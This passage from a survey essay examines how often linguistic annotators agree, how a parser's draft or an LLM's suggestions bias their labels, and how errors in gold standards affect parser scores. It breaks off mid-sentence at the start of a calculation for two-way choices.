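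That count arguably somewhat understates the gaps in the scheme's rules. The scheme leaves the status of words like "swimming" to whatever dictionary the annotators agree to use, and theirs had no definitions or examples. Someone could reasonably call this a gap too. Adding the participles and the routine extensions to the 15 gives 50 cases, or 31% of the disagreements that the experimental set-up did not cause. Slips and missing information account for the other 69%, so human limits remain the larger cause. However, Babarczy and Sampson were judging their own disagreements, and their method cannot detect mistakes that both of them made.

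The "Medau" case also shows how a precise rule can replace one kind of disagreement with another. A name may refer to a person, an organisation or a building, and Babarczy and colleagues note that asking which one it means in a given sentence is often pointless. The scheme therefore tags every name by its original bearer. "Medau" counts as a surname because the society's exercise system was named after the man who pioneered it, but an annotator has to know this history to choose the right tag.

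### The harder parts of a tree

Sampson and Babarczy (2008), in *Definitional and human constraints on structural annotation of English*, extended the comparison from single words to phrases and clauses, again using independent annotations of the same texts by experienced people working from the same published guidelines. Precise boundaries between categories were hard to define, but annotators' difficulty in following the rules still limited agreement more than the difficulty of writing them.

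Sampson and Babarczy also found that sentences often allow two structures with no practical difference between them, as with the boatload of samurai warriors.

Sampson and Babarczy found much lower agreement on the functions of the parts of a clause than in any other area they examined. Annotators had to decide, for example, whether a phrase completes the verb's meaning or adds a circumstance such as time or place. In "She relied on the map", "on the map" completes the verb, while in "She slept on the train", "on the train" adds a place. "She lives on the coast" is harder to classify because "on the coast" names a place, but "she lives" sounds unfinished without it. The categories are hard to define precisely, so training annotators better would not necessarily solve the problem. Sampson and Babarczy consider this area particularly important for how people use language.

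Haverinen, Ginter and colleagues studied the Finnish Turku Dependency Treebank in *A Dependency-based Analysis of Treebank Annotation Errors*. Two people annotated nearly every sentence independently, then resolved their differences together. The individual annotators had an overall F1 of 89.5% against the resolved version, but only 69.8% on infinitive clauses that complete a verb and 72.2% on adjectives that do so. A frequent mistake was labeling a direct object as an ordinary noun modifier. Comparisons and clauses joined by a semicolon were also difficult.

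The 89.5% is the annotators' average accuracy, and the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other must have been lower. If one annotator was right in every dispute, each disagreement counts as an error for only one of them. An average error rate of 10.5% then implies that the two disagreed on about 21% of words and agreed on about 79%. Agreement would be closer to 89.5% only if both were usually wrong when they differed. Comparing this treebank's 89.5% with the MIT students' 90.33% would therefore be misleading.

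Haverinen and colleagues also describe how a rule can settle an ambiguity without ensuring agreement. In "The man came into the train in a brown coat", the phrase "in a brown coat" could modify "man" or "came". The treebank decides by word order, so the phrase modifies "man" when it comes right after that word and "came" when it comes at the end of the sentence. The rule is clear, but annotators easily overlook it when they work fast. The resulting disagreement counts as an error, though without the rule it would be a difference of interpretation.

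### Are some cases debatable whatever the rules say?

In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) argue that many disagreements reflect real uncertainty in linguistics and that annotation projects should preserve them. One of their examples is "his" in "Noam likes his car", which some linguists call a determiner, like "the", and others a pronoun. Another is "social" in "social media", which could be an adjective or part of a compound noun.

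In one study, annotators with linguistics degrees tagged newspaper text, transcribed conversation and Twitter posts, with 500 sentences or posts of each kind annotated twice. They chose among 12 tags, and the researchers deliberately gave them no guidelines for hard cases. The pairs of tags they confused were similar across all three kinds of text. Rank correlations between the patterns of confusion ranged from 0.64 to 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

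Annotators can make the same mistake repeatedly, so a regular pattern of disagreement does not prove that both answers are defensible. Two of the five Finnish annotators tended to confuse subjects with objects, although most such cases are not hard to decide. To test whether disputed tags were defensible, Plank and colleagues searched a section of the Penn Treebank for words that had different tags in identical surroundings, and asked three linguists with doctorates whether each tag was plausible there. Only about 20% of the conflicting tags were errors. The team estimates that, even without guidelines, fewer than 2% of all tags lacked any linguistic justification. The three linguists agreed with each other 86% of the time, so it is not always clear whether a tag is an error or a debatable choice.

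Plank and colleagues also gave ten examples to nine linguistics faculty members, who disagreed about the best analysis of eight. That count may overstate how divided they were. If a single dissenter counted as disagreement, and each person independently had a 90% chance of choosing the usual answer, they would still disagree on about six of the ten.

The main difference from the SUSANNE experiment is the guidelines. Plank and colleagues withheld guidelines and found that about 80% of conflicts were debatable. Babarczy and Sampson used unusually complete ones and attributed only 8% of their disagreements to the rules. Both results can be right, because if the guidelines class "his" as a determiner, labelling it a pronoun becomes an error, although English hasn't changed. A high agreement rate can therefore mean that annotators followed the same rules on many debatable questions, and it doesn't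 show that linguists would accept the answers. Plank and colleagues object that pursuing agreement through such rules biases models towards one linguistic theory.

*THIVLVC* (2026), a study of Latin parsing, reports cases that even the detailed Universal Dependencies guidelines do not fully resolve, such as whether "hic" means "this" or "here". The gold standard records only one analysis, so a parser that chooses the other loses points. According to the paper, it is also widely recognised as difficult to distinguish phrases that complete a verb from those that add a circumstance. Sampson and Babarczy found the same kind of problem in English.

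The balance between error and interpretation also varies between tasks. For *ArabiGEE* (2026), a scheme for explaining grammatical errors in Arabic, the two designers independently annotated 1,000 pairs of wrong and corrected words and disagreed on 28%. About 60% of the disagreements were oversights, such as a missed label or a forgotten rule, so even the designers often failed to follow their own scheme. The rest were differences of interpretation. The task differs from treebank annotation, and annotators could give several labels to one pair, which left more room for mismatches.

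### Agreement in recent treebanks

Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), in *AfriSUD*, present treebanks for nine African languages, each annotated by native speakers. Four of the languages had enough sentences annotated twice to estimate agreement. Zeldes, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *A UD Treebank for Bohairic Coptic*, measured agreement on a form of Coptic still used in church. *Thai Universal Dependency Treebank* (2024) compared its annotators' work with an expert's. The table also includes the MIT students' reviewed annotations:

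| Language | Sentences compared | Average length in tokens | Heads | Heads and relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runyankore | 975 | 9 | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| Bohairic Coptic | 166 | 37 | 95.3% | not reported (relations alone: 95.1%) |
| English, after review | 300 | 24 | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| Yorùbá | 110 | 17 | 89.6% | 79.8% |
| Efik | 1,300 | 15 | 88.6% | 86.1% |
| Thai | 20 | 20 | 85% | 78% |
| Kinyarwanda | 384 | 23 | 82.2% | 76.0% |

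Among the four African languages, agreement on heads is highest for the shortest sentences and lowest for the longest. This makes sense, since a longer sentence has more possible heads for each word. But the Coptic annotators agreed on about 95% of heads in much longer sentences, so length alone cannot determine agreement.

Zeldes and colleagues think their annotators agreed more often because they had more experience. They were postgraduate researchers who knew Coptic annotation well, whereas students new to the work had scored in the 80s on an earlier treebank of another Coptic dialect. The newer project could also adapt the earlier one's guidelines, which may have helped.

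The languages also pose different problems. In Kinyarwanda, "gukora" can be a verb meaning "to do" or a noun meaning "the act of doing", much like "swimming" in English. In Yorùbá, several auxiliaries can appear together, and the team had to agree to treat the first as the head. Agreement on heads alone was almost ten points higher than agreement on heads and relations together in Yorùbá, but only about one point higher in Runyankore.

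All of these figures come from samples, some very small. The Thai treebank contains 3,627 trees, but the comparison covers only 20, or 399 words. Even if every word were an independent test, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% agreement would run from about 74% to 82%. The Coptic sample comes from two of the treebank's six works, a saint's life and a collection of stories about monks, and includes none of the biblical texts that make up more than half of the treebank. For five of the nine African languages, Buzaaba and colleagues had too little overlap to give a reliable estimate.

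An agreement figure may also come from an easier task than drawing syntax trees. Matlatipov and Aripov's *UzUDT* reports agreement coefficients above 0.90 for an Uzbek treebank, but these cover dictionary forms, part-of-speech tags and grammatical features such as case.

Some treebanks have only one annotator. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a collection of medieval Latin documents annotated entirely by the paper's author, who checked consistency by comparing decisions about identical word sequences that came up in different rounds of work. The heads matched in 100% of these decisions, the relations in 99.65% and the tags in 99.30%. Only two sequences received different analyses. In one of them, the author had tagged "quoquina" first one way and then another, as a noun and as an adverb, and considers both choices defensible. These figures measure test-retest consistency, which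 is how often one person gives the same answer at a later time, and the paper notes that another annotator might have applied the scheme differently.

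## Do annotators agree more when they correct a machine's draft?

The MIT students who agreed on 90.33% of heads and relations worked without a parser's draft, but many treebank annotators start from one. Berzak and colleagues point out that the Penn Treebank had people correct a program's output, and that later projects for German, French and Arabic did the same. Correcting a draft is faster than annotating from scratch, which matters when a team has millions of words to cover. It also tends to raise agreement, either because annotators make fewer mistakes or because they are all looking at the same draft.

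### The Penn Treebank experiment

Marcus and colleagues compared the two methods at the start of their project. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics worked on eight 2,000-word samples. Each annotator tagged four samples by hand and then corrected a program's tags on the other four.

| | Tagging by hand | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
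| Agreement between annotators | 92.8% | 95.9% |
| Match with a benchmark | 94.6% | 96.0% |

Later papers usually quote 96.5% agreement for correcting. That figure leaves out one text full of a symbol for chemical and other formulas, because the guidelines did not cover the symbol. The team concluded that correcting was faster, more consistent and more accurate, and adopted it.

The design favoured correcting in two ways. Every annotator did the hand tagging first, so they had more practice by the time they began correcting. They had also trained for 15 hours on correcting and only six on tagging. The benchmark is also a problem, because the team made it by converting and hand-correcting the tags of an older collection, the Brown Corpus. The program that produced the drafts was also trained on Brown Corpus tags, so the same questionable tag could appear in both the draft and the benchmark,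 and an annotator who left it unchanged would count as accurate.

The Penn team deliberately used incomplete drafts for sentence structure. Its parser, Fidditch, left a phrase unattached if it could not determine where the phrase belonged. An annotator working on "He eats pizza with olives" would have received "with olives" unattached and had to decide where to put it. Modern parsers output a complete tree, so the annotator starts with a draft in which even the difficult decisions have already been made.

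### Three gold standards for the same sentences

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a value they have already seen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. To find out whether it affects trained annotators, Berzak and colleagues took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and had the MIT students produce three gold standards for them:

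- **Human:** one student analysed the sentence from scratch and another corrected the analysis.
- **Turbo:** a third student corrected the output of a program called the Turbo parser.
- **RBG:** a fourth student corrected the output of the RBG parser.

Nobody told the students whether a person or a program had produced the analysis in front of them. The form also made them approve or correct every word explicitly, so that they could not simply skim past a mistake. The researchers then scored both parsers on all three versions. These are the labelled attachment scores:

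| Gold standard | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers score almost the same on the human version, but each beats the other by about four points on the version made from its own output. Berzak and colleagues call this parser-specific bias. A team that tested both parsers on a treebank drafted by Turbo would wrongly conclude that Turbo was much better.

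Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on the version made from the other parser's output than on the human version. Both were trained on the same treebank and often produced the same analyses, which the students left in place. This shared bias can inflate a parser's score even when another parser produced the draft. Together, the two effects lower Turbo's error rate from 17.7% on the human version to 10.8% on the version made from its own output, a reduction of 39%. The reduction is 32% for RBG, and the average is about 36%.

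The parsers may have been right where the human version was wrong, so higher scores alone do not prove that the parser-based versions are worse. The fifth student therefore ranked the answers wherever the versions differed, without knowing which version each came from. These judges preferred the human version's choice of head 64% of the time against Turbo's version and 61% against RBG's. For relations, the figures were 62% and 58%.

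Judges strongly preferred the human version only when the two parsers disagreed. If a student had approved a head that differed from both the other parser's choice and the human version, judges sided with the human version about 78% of the time. If both parsers had made the same choice, the figure was 58% for heads and 52% for relations, which is close to chance. Much of the shared bias therefore seems to involve answers about as good as the human ones. Berzak and colleagues suggest that annotators could safely review a draft where several parsers agree and analyse the rest from scratch.

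Two people had worked on each sentence of the human version but only one on each sentence of the parser-based versions, so the judges' preference for the human version may partly reflect the second person's work. This difference can't explain the parser-specific bias, because the Turbo and RBG versions both had one person working on each sentence.

### Two studies that found no harm

Babarczy and colleagues expected annotators to accept an automatic tagger's suggestions too readily, but found little sign of it. The two experts in the SUSANNE scheme tagged new texts with different tools and then swapped tools. When one tagged by hand and the other chose from a dictionary's list of possible tags, they agreed on about 98% of items, with tags sorted into 160 groups. This matches their result when both had used the list.

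When one expert instead corrected the single tag that an automatic tagger proposed, agreement fell to 96.3% in one run and 95.4% in the other. The team traced many of the disagreements to systematic differences between the tagger and the SUSANNE rules. Discounting these raised agreement to 98.1% and 97.3%. The tools mainly saved time. Tagging 3,000 words took more than five hours by hand and less than two hours by correction.

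The discounted cases make up 134 of the 300 disagreements. For instance, the tagger could label "disturbing" as an adjective where the SUSANNE rules require a participle. Babarczy and colleagues treat this as a conflict between two tagging schemes. But an expert who knows the rule and still leaves "adjective" in place has followed the draft, unless the two experts had agreed in advance to ignore such cases. The study also had no separate gold standard, so the researchers inferred accuracy from agreement.

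In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) tested drafts from a much better parser on Czech syntax. For each text, two annotators corrected the parser's output while two others worked from scratch. The people who set the guidelines then resolved the differences among all four versions to make a gold standard. When annotators had no other support, working from scratch took about 1.7 times as long as correcting a draft. Labelled attachment accuracy was 95.0% with the draft and 94.5% without it, well within the margin of error. Annotators agreed more when they corrected a draft, which the researchers attribute to the parser's influence on annotators' judgement. They recommend using drafts because drafts save time and do not reduce quality.

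Those results support the worry about agreement. The study's kappas convert to raw disagreement on the head or relation of about 8.4% of words when two annotators worked from scratch, and about 4.7% when they corrected a draft. Their error rates hardly changed, from 5.5% to 5.0%. Two people who each get 5% of words wrong would disagree on about 10% if they never made the same mistake, so the correctors must have made many of the same ones. The figures imply that identical errors rose from roughly 1% of words to between 2% and 3%, although rounding and small samples make this approximate.

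So the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mikulová and colleagues did not compare rival parsers on gold standards drafted by each, and their results leave parser-specific bias untested. On quality, several differences in design could matter:

- **The draft.** The Czech parser scored about 91% on its usual test. The English parsers scored about 82% on the learners' essays, so their drafts gave annotators many more errors to miss.
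- **The human alternative.** The Czech study compared one person's correction with one person's analysis from scratch. Berzak and colleagues compared one person's correction with the work of two people.
- **The annotators.** Babarczy and Sampson were using a scheme they knew thoroughly, whereas the MIT students were applying someone else's guidelines to ungrammatical sentences.

None of the experiments varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Draft quality is a plausible candidate.

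### Why independence matters

Suppose two annotators working separately would agree on 60 of 100 difficult words, and each would also match a parser's draft on 60. If both instead start from the draft, and each accepts it without thinking on a random half of the words, they will both accept it on about 25 words and agree on all of those. On the other 75, at least one of them still makes a real judgement, and they agree on 60%, or 45 words. Agreement rises from 60% to 70%, although neither annotator has become better at the task.

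A bad draft can lower agreement. If independent judgement would match the draft on only 30 of the 100 words, the same arithmetic gives 55% agreement, because one annotator often follows the draft where the other corrects it. Berzak and colleagues therefore warn of spurious disagreement as well as spurious agreement.

Agreement is therefore evidence that guidelines produce consistent judgements only if the annotators judged independently. A shared draft changes the human agreement rate that is supposed to be the ceiling for parsers, and it also raises the score of the parser being compared with that ceiling. A parser might appear to reach human level largely because the humans had copied its output. This is why Berzak and colleagues kept parsers out of their agreement experiment.

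### When the draft comes from a language model

As AI responses get longer and more technical, people find them harder to judge unaided, which gives developers a reason to show annotators a machine's opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, proposes showing raters critiques written by a model, but warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it.

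In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the closest modern parallel to the parser experiment, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online annotators to mark themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some annotators worked alone and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. A majority of the five annotators on each excerpt endorsed 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone, and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. All five endorsed 8% of the labels when they worked alone and 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance.

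The researchers then scored GPT-4, treating the majority's labels as a gold standard. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions did not save time. Schroeder and colleagues warn that giving several annotators the same suggestions will inflate agreement between them. Their task has no agreed correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were worse, only that they were much closer to the model's.

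Where answers can be checked, raters' accuracy depends on the kind of help they get. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people judge whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. On 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them only the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and did not reduce accuracy where its verdict was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the verdict with reasoning and confidence lowered accuracy overall.

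Neither experiment measured agreement on preference labels, and experts might resist suggestions better than these online workers did. But over-reliance would be harder to detect with preferences. Jain and colleagues could detect it because they had gold labels for every sentence, and there is no gold label for which of two poems a person really prefers.

Some preference data already mixes the two kinds of judgement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts a label as "human annotation" even if the annotator consulted a leading language model and followed criteria that a model had drafted for that pair. Annotators may not rely entirely on the model, and they are responsible for the final decision. Reward models trained on these labels did better than those trained on unaided ones, so the help may well have improved the labels. But agreement between two such annotators would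 be partly agreement between the models they consulted. The final human check may also be weaker than it sounds. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters had reversed their recorded preferences.

Annotators may also use a model without being asked. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated that the share of survey answers written with a language model ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online said they had seen model-written ones, and most of the 44 had recognised them by their style.

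A preference label is a choice between A and B, so it has no writing style that could reveal whether the annotator used AI. Researchers can try to prevent AI use instead. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, the team told annotators not to use AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical test that needs only the labels. The researcher asks a language model the same questions, then groups the items by the model's answer and examines each group separately. Suppose the model chose A on 100 pairs of responses, and two conscientious annotators both chose B on the same 20 of them. The annotators agree on every pair, but one annotator's answer to a pair matches the other's answer to a different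 pair only 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. The score is the difference, 0.32, which reflects judgement that the model's answers cannot explain. An annotator who copied the model would choose A every time, match the other annotator equally often on the same pair and on different pairs, and so score zero.

The test worked well on simulated annotators who cheated by copying the model or answering at random on some items. It is much less reliable for annotators who form their own view and then decide when to defer to the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting these annotators may require checking many of their answers against known correct answers, which preference data often lacks.

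## Did disagreement between annotators limit the accuracy of parsers?

The rate at which annotators agree has not been an upper limit on the accuracy of programs. On Wall Street Journal sentences, the MIT students agreed on 95.65% of part-of-speech tags, 94.17% of heads, and 90.33% of heads and relations together, and programs have exceeded all three rates.

### Scores beside agreement

Berzak and colleagues made the first comparison in 2016. By then, taggers had been scoring above 97% on Wall Street Journal text for more than a decade, and the best version of the Stanford tagger had reached 97.24% in 2003. Recent parsers by Weiss and colleagues and by Andor and colleagues found the right head for 94.26% and 94.61% of words, respectively.

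The parser in *Rethinking Self-Attention* (Mrini, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2019) appears to have the highest score since then. It got the head right for 97.42% of words, and both the head and the relation right for 96.26%. The parser in *Scaling Graph-Based Dependency Parsing with Arc Vectorization and Attention-Based Refinement* (Floquet, Le Roux and colleagues, 2025) came within a fraction of a point of both figures. The best result in *Reformulation and Equivalence of Bock's Algorithm for Exact Dependency Parsing* (2026) is lower, at 95.10% for heads and relations, excluding punctuation. Mrini and colleagues also list a 2016 parser by Choe and Charniak that got 95.9% of heads right, more than either parser Berzak and colleagues cited.

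| System | What had to match | Score | Human agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger, 2003 | Tag | 97.24% | 95.65% | +1.59 |
| Parser, 2015 | Head | 94.26% | 94.17% | +0.09 |
| Parser, 2016 | Head | 94.61% | 94.17% | +0.44 |
| Parser, 2016 | Head | 95.9% | 94.17% | +1.7 |
| Parser, 2019 | Head | 97.42% | 94.17% | +3.25 |
| Parser, 2019 | Head and relation | 96.26% | 90.33% | +5.93 |
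| Parser, 2025 | Head | 97.38% | 94.17% | +3.21 |
| Parser, 2025 | Head and relation | 95.92% | 90.33% | +5.59 |

The two smallest leads could be noise, because an agreement rate from 300 sentences has a margin of error of at least half a percentage point. The 2019 lead is too large to be noise. The parser differed from the treebank on 2.6% of heads, while the students differed from each other on 5.8%.

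Berzak and colleagues warned that the parser scores and the agreement rates are not fully comparable. The students used Universal Dependencies, whereas the parsers in the comparison used the older Stanford dependencies. In "He eats pizza with a fork", Universal Dependencies attaches "fork" to "eats" and "with" to "fork". The Stanford scheme attaches "with" to "eats" and "fork" to "with". A parser that followed the Stanford scheme perfectly would get only four of the six heads right under the students' rules, although "with a fork" modifies "eats" in both trees.

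The parsers were also tested on trees that a program had produced by converting the Penn annotators' phrase brackets into heads and relations. Such a program converts the same pattern of brackets the same way every time, which gives a parser a regular rule to learn, whereas the students had to make each choice by hand. Some of the parsers' lead may therefore come from having trees that were easier to predict.

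### How a parser can outscore human agreement

A parser only has to predict the labels in one treebank, and it trains on tens of thousands of sentences from that treebank. It learns both English grammar and the treebank's own conventions, such as whether "with" or "fork" is the head of "with a fork". The MIT students had seen far fewer examples of one another's decisions.

Language models that have not trained on a treebank give some idea of how much its annotation conventions matter. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (2026) tested models that saw only a few worked examples in their prompts. On Universal Dependencies data, they got the head right for 80–82% of words, and both the head and the relation right for 72–73%. A parser trained on treebank data scored 90.7% and 88.0%. Counting relations as well as heads lowered the prompted models' scores by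 eight or nine points but the trained parser's by less than three, so the prompted models had particular trouble with the treebank's relation labels.

Language models do much better after training on a treebank. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing* (2025), trained models identified the correct head for about 95% of English words, and both the correct head and relation for about 93%. The improvement can't all be attributed to learning the treebank's conventions, because training may also have taught the models grammar and the two papers tested different models.

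*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) examined individual mismatches between GPT-4o-mini's tags and the gold standard in a test on 25 sentences. The model matched about 90% of the gold-standard tags, and many of its "errors" were arguably correct tags that broke a treebank convention. The paper concludes that well-instructed language models are "effectively flawless" at tagging, but 25 sentences are far too few to establish that.

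A corpus's labels can reflect one annotator's personal habits. In *A Maximum Entropy Model for Part-Of-Speech Tagging*, Ratnaparkhi gave a tagger extra information about 29 words that it often got wrong, but accuracy rose only from 96.43% to 96.49%. One of the words was "about", which is a preposition in "stories about communities" but can count as an adverb in "about 20 people". Ratnaparkhi plotted the tags for "about" article by article and found that the balance between preposition and adverb shifted exactly where the annotator changed. "Ago", "chief", "yen" and several other words showed a similar pattern.

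Ratnaparkhi then trained and tested the original tagger on articles labeled by a single annotator. Accuracy rose to 97.04%, even though the training text had shrunk from about 963,000 words to 571,000. The single-annotator test set had only 44,478 words and may have been slightly easier to tag than the full test set. But less training data would normally lower a tagger's accuracy, so consistent labels are the more likely explanation for the rise.

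A parser's score depends on how well its training labels predict its test labels. Berzak and colleagues instead measured how well a different group of people, using a different scheme, predicted one another's labels. Their agreement rate would be more relevant to a parser trained on one MIT student's trees and tested on another's, but nobody ran that test.

### Where flaws in the gold standard cost points

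Errors in the labels did lower scores. Blaheta, in *Handling noisy training and testing data*, examined the mistakes of a program that added function tags to the Penn Treebank. These tags mark the role of a phrase, such as subject or time. For each mismatch with the treebank, Blaheta looked at the sentence and decided what had gone wrong:

| Cause of the mismatch | Share |
|---|---|
| The program chose the wrong tag | 44% |
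| The program received a wrong parse as input | 20% |
| The treebank was wrong | 18% |
| Annotators had followed inconsistent conventions | 13% |
| The guidelines did not clearly favour either answer | 6% |

More than a third of the apparent errors therefore came from the treebank or its guidelines. Blaheta made 235 corrections to section 24 of the treebank, which researchers often use to test systems during development, and rescored the same output. F1 rose from 95.70% to 96.16% on grammatical tags such as subject, and from 78.94% to 81.42% on tags for meanings such as time and manner. In both groups, mistakes in the treebank had caused about 11% of the program's apparent error.

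Those gains may overstate the program's accuracy. Blaheta found most of the treebank's errors by checking where the program disagreed with it, so this method would have missed any error that the program had copied. For this reason, Blaheta expected corrections by other researchers to lower the program's score.

Dickinson and Meurers, in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, found errors without relying on a tagger's output. Newspapers repeat themselves, so the same string of words often occurs more than once in a treebank. If a word has different tags in two copies of a long string, at least one of the tags is probably wrong. Their example is this string, in which "off" is a preposition in one copy and a particle (part of the verb "ward off") in another:

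"to ward off a hostile takeover attempt by two European shipping concerns"

The program finds such cases by building up from single words:

1. List every word that has more than one tag somewhere in the collection, such as "off".
2. Add one neighbouring word on either side, giving strings such as "ward off" and "off a". Keep a string only if it occurs again with different tags.
3. Keep extending the surviving strings until none of them recurs with a difference.

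The same word can correctly have different tags in different places. Dickinson and Meurers considered a difference in tags more likely to be an error in a long repeated string than in a short one, and less likely at the edge of a string, where the word that decides the tag may lie just outside. For example, "joined" began a 37-word string that appeared more than once. It was correctly tagged as a participle in one copy, where it followed "has", and as an ordinary past tense in another.

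In the Wall Street Journal texts, the program found 2,495 varying words in strings of at least six words. Dickinson and Meurers checked them by hand and judged 2,436, or 98%, to be errors, which took 4,417 tag corrections to fix. The other 59 were genuine ambiguities, and 57 of those were at the edge of their string.

In their similar search, Plank and colleagues classed only about 20% of conflicting tags as errors, partly because they asked whether a linguist could defend each tag. Dickinson and Meurers asked whether the treebank should have used the same tag both times, and the answer can be yes even when both tags are defensible.

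In 140 of their cases the tags clearly should have matched, but the guidelines did not specify which tag was right. "Motors" in "General Motors" was tagged as a singular name 35 times and as a plural one 51 times, and "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" was tagged as singular 42 times and as plural 30 times.

The method finds only errors in repeated text. The Wall Street Journal collection has about 1.3 million words, so the 4,417 corrections affected roughly a third of 1% of them. If the Penn team's estimate that about 3% of tags were wrong holds for these texts, most of the errors remained.

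### Slips and habits

Errors in the test labels lower a system's score when the system could not have predicted them. Blaheta found the word "long" tagged as an adjective where it was clearly a verb, and a phrase from "think about" tagged as a location. These look like typing mistakes or lapses of attention. No system can learn to predict such slips, so if they affect 1% of the test labels, a system that is always correct will score about 99%. Another system could score higher only by making the same mistakes by chance.

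Parsers can learn systematic errors. If annotators always mislabel a construction in the same way, a parser that learns the mistake loses no points, while one that labels the construction correctly loses points every time.

Matching the labels is harder when annotators have different habits. According to Blaheta, the annotators of six of the treebank's sections sometimes tagged "ago" as a preposition, while those of the other sections always tagged it as an adverb. The six include section 24 but not section 23, the standard test for parsers. A tagger that always chose "adverb" would match every "ago" in section 23 but lose points in section 24 simply because the annotators' habits differed.

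Inconsistent labels can limit a tagger's accuracy, but the limit can be higher than the rate at which annotators agree. For "General Motors", a tagger with no information about who annotated each article would do best by always choosing "plural", which matches 51 of the 86 labels, or 59%. Two of the 86 labels picked at random match each other only about 52% of the time, so the limit is seven points above the agreement rate.

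### What the last few points of accuracy mean

Once scores are high, a small number of bad labels makes up a large share of the remaining errors. Blaheta pointed out that a one-point improvement removes 4% of the errors of a system that scores 75%, but 20% of the errors of one that scores 95%. That improvement could come from better analysis or from reproducing the treebank's mistakes.

Padró and Màrquez, in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers*, worked out how far a score can differ from true accuracy. Let $C$ be the share of test labels that are wrong. Let $t$ be the tagger's accuracy on words with correct test labels, and $u$ its accuracy on words with wrong ones. When both the tagger and the test label are wrong, let $p$ be the probability that they make the same mistake. The observed score $K$ and the true accuracy $x$ are then

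$$K = (1-C)\,t + C(1-u)\,p \qquad x = (1-C)\,t + C\,u$$

The last term of $K$ is credit for copied mistakes. The last term of $x$ is correct work that the test marks as wrong.

If 3% of the labels are wrong, a tagger that is always correct scores 97%. The Stanford tagger scored 97.24%, so if the 3% estimate holds for the sections used to test it, the tagger must have reproduced some of the treebank's errors. *A Hybrid Environment for Syntax-Semantic Tagging* gives the extreme case, in which a tagger that scores 100% on a test with 5% wrong labels is wrong 5% of the time.

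Errors in the test labels can also make it unclear which of two systems is better. Padró and Màrquez compared two taggers that scored 91.35% and 92.82% on words with more than one possible tag (96.86% and 97.39% on all words). Assuming that 3% of the labels were wrong, they calculated that the first tagger's true accuracy on the ambiguous words could be anywhere from 90.75% to 93.99%, and the second's from 92.22% to 95.55%. The ranges overlap, so the two could be equally accurate.

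The formulas imply that, for that to happen, the second tagger would have to copy about 25 more of every 100 wrong labels than the first, assuming each tagger either corrects a wrong label or copies it. That is a large difference for two taggers trained on the same text, though a tagger that is better at learning patterns may also be better at learning an annotator's mistakes.

Recent parsers differ much less in accuracy than those two taggers. Floquet and colleagues tested parsers of several designs, with 4 million to 100 million adjustable parameters, and averaged eight training runs for each. Every average for heads on the Wall Street Journal test fell between 97.31% and 97.38%. But on treebanks for 12 languages, enlarging one of the new designs raised its average score for heads and relations from 92.98% to 93.25%. Unpredictable labels in the Wall Street Journal test could explain why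 extra size did not help there, but so could a weakness that all the parsers share. Somebody would have to recheck the heads the parsers miss to tell the two explanations apart.

A high average can also hide poor performance on difficult sentences. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* tested the Stanford parser, an older, widely used program, on 20 sentences in which a phrase like "with a fork" could attach in two places. The parser got 10 right, no better than guessing, while GPT-4 got 19. Such phrases are a small part of ordinary text, so a parser can often get them wrong and still score well. Suvanto found in *Part-of-speech taggers' performance reduces on novel data sets* that standard taggers with reported accuracies of about 97% did worse on a new test set, although that set was meant to be challenging.

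These findings do not show that the parsers' progress since 2016 was illusory. The best score for heads rose from 95.9% in 2016 to 97.42% in 2019, and none of these studies traces most of that rise to copied mistakes. Disagreement between annotators did not prevent parsers from scoring above 94.17%. But the best systems are now less than a tenth of a point apart, so their scores cannot show which analyses English more accurately and which has learned more of the Penn annotators' habits.

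## Can a system agree with annotators more than they agree with each other?

Parsers have scored above the rate at which annotators agree with each other, but those comparisons mix two annotation schemes. A choice between two labels gives a cleaner test, because we can calculate the best possible system's score with simple arithmetic. For example, annotators might decide whether "with a fork" attaches to the verb or the noun, or which of two AI responses is better.

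### The arithmetic of a two-way choice

Suppose a share $p$ of all suitable annotators would choose the first option on a given item. Two annotators picked at random agree if both choose the first option or both choose the second, so the probability that they agree is

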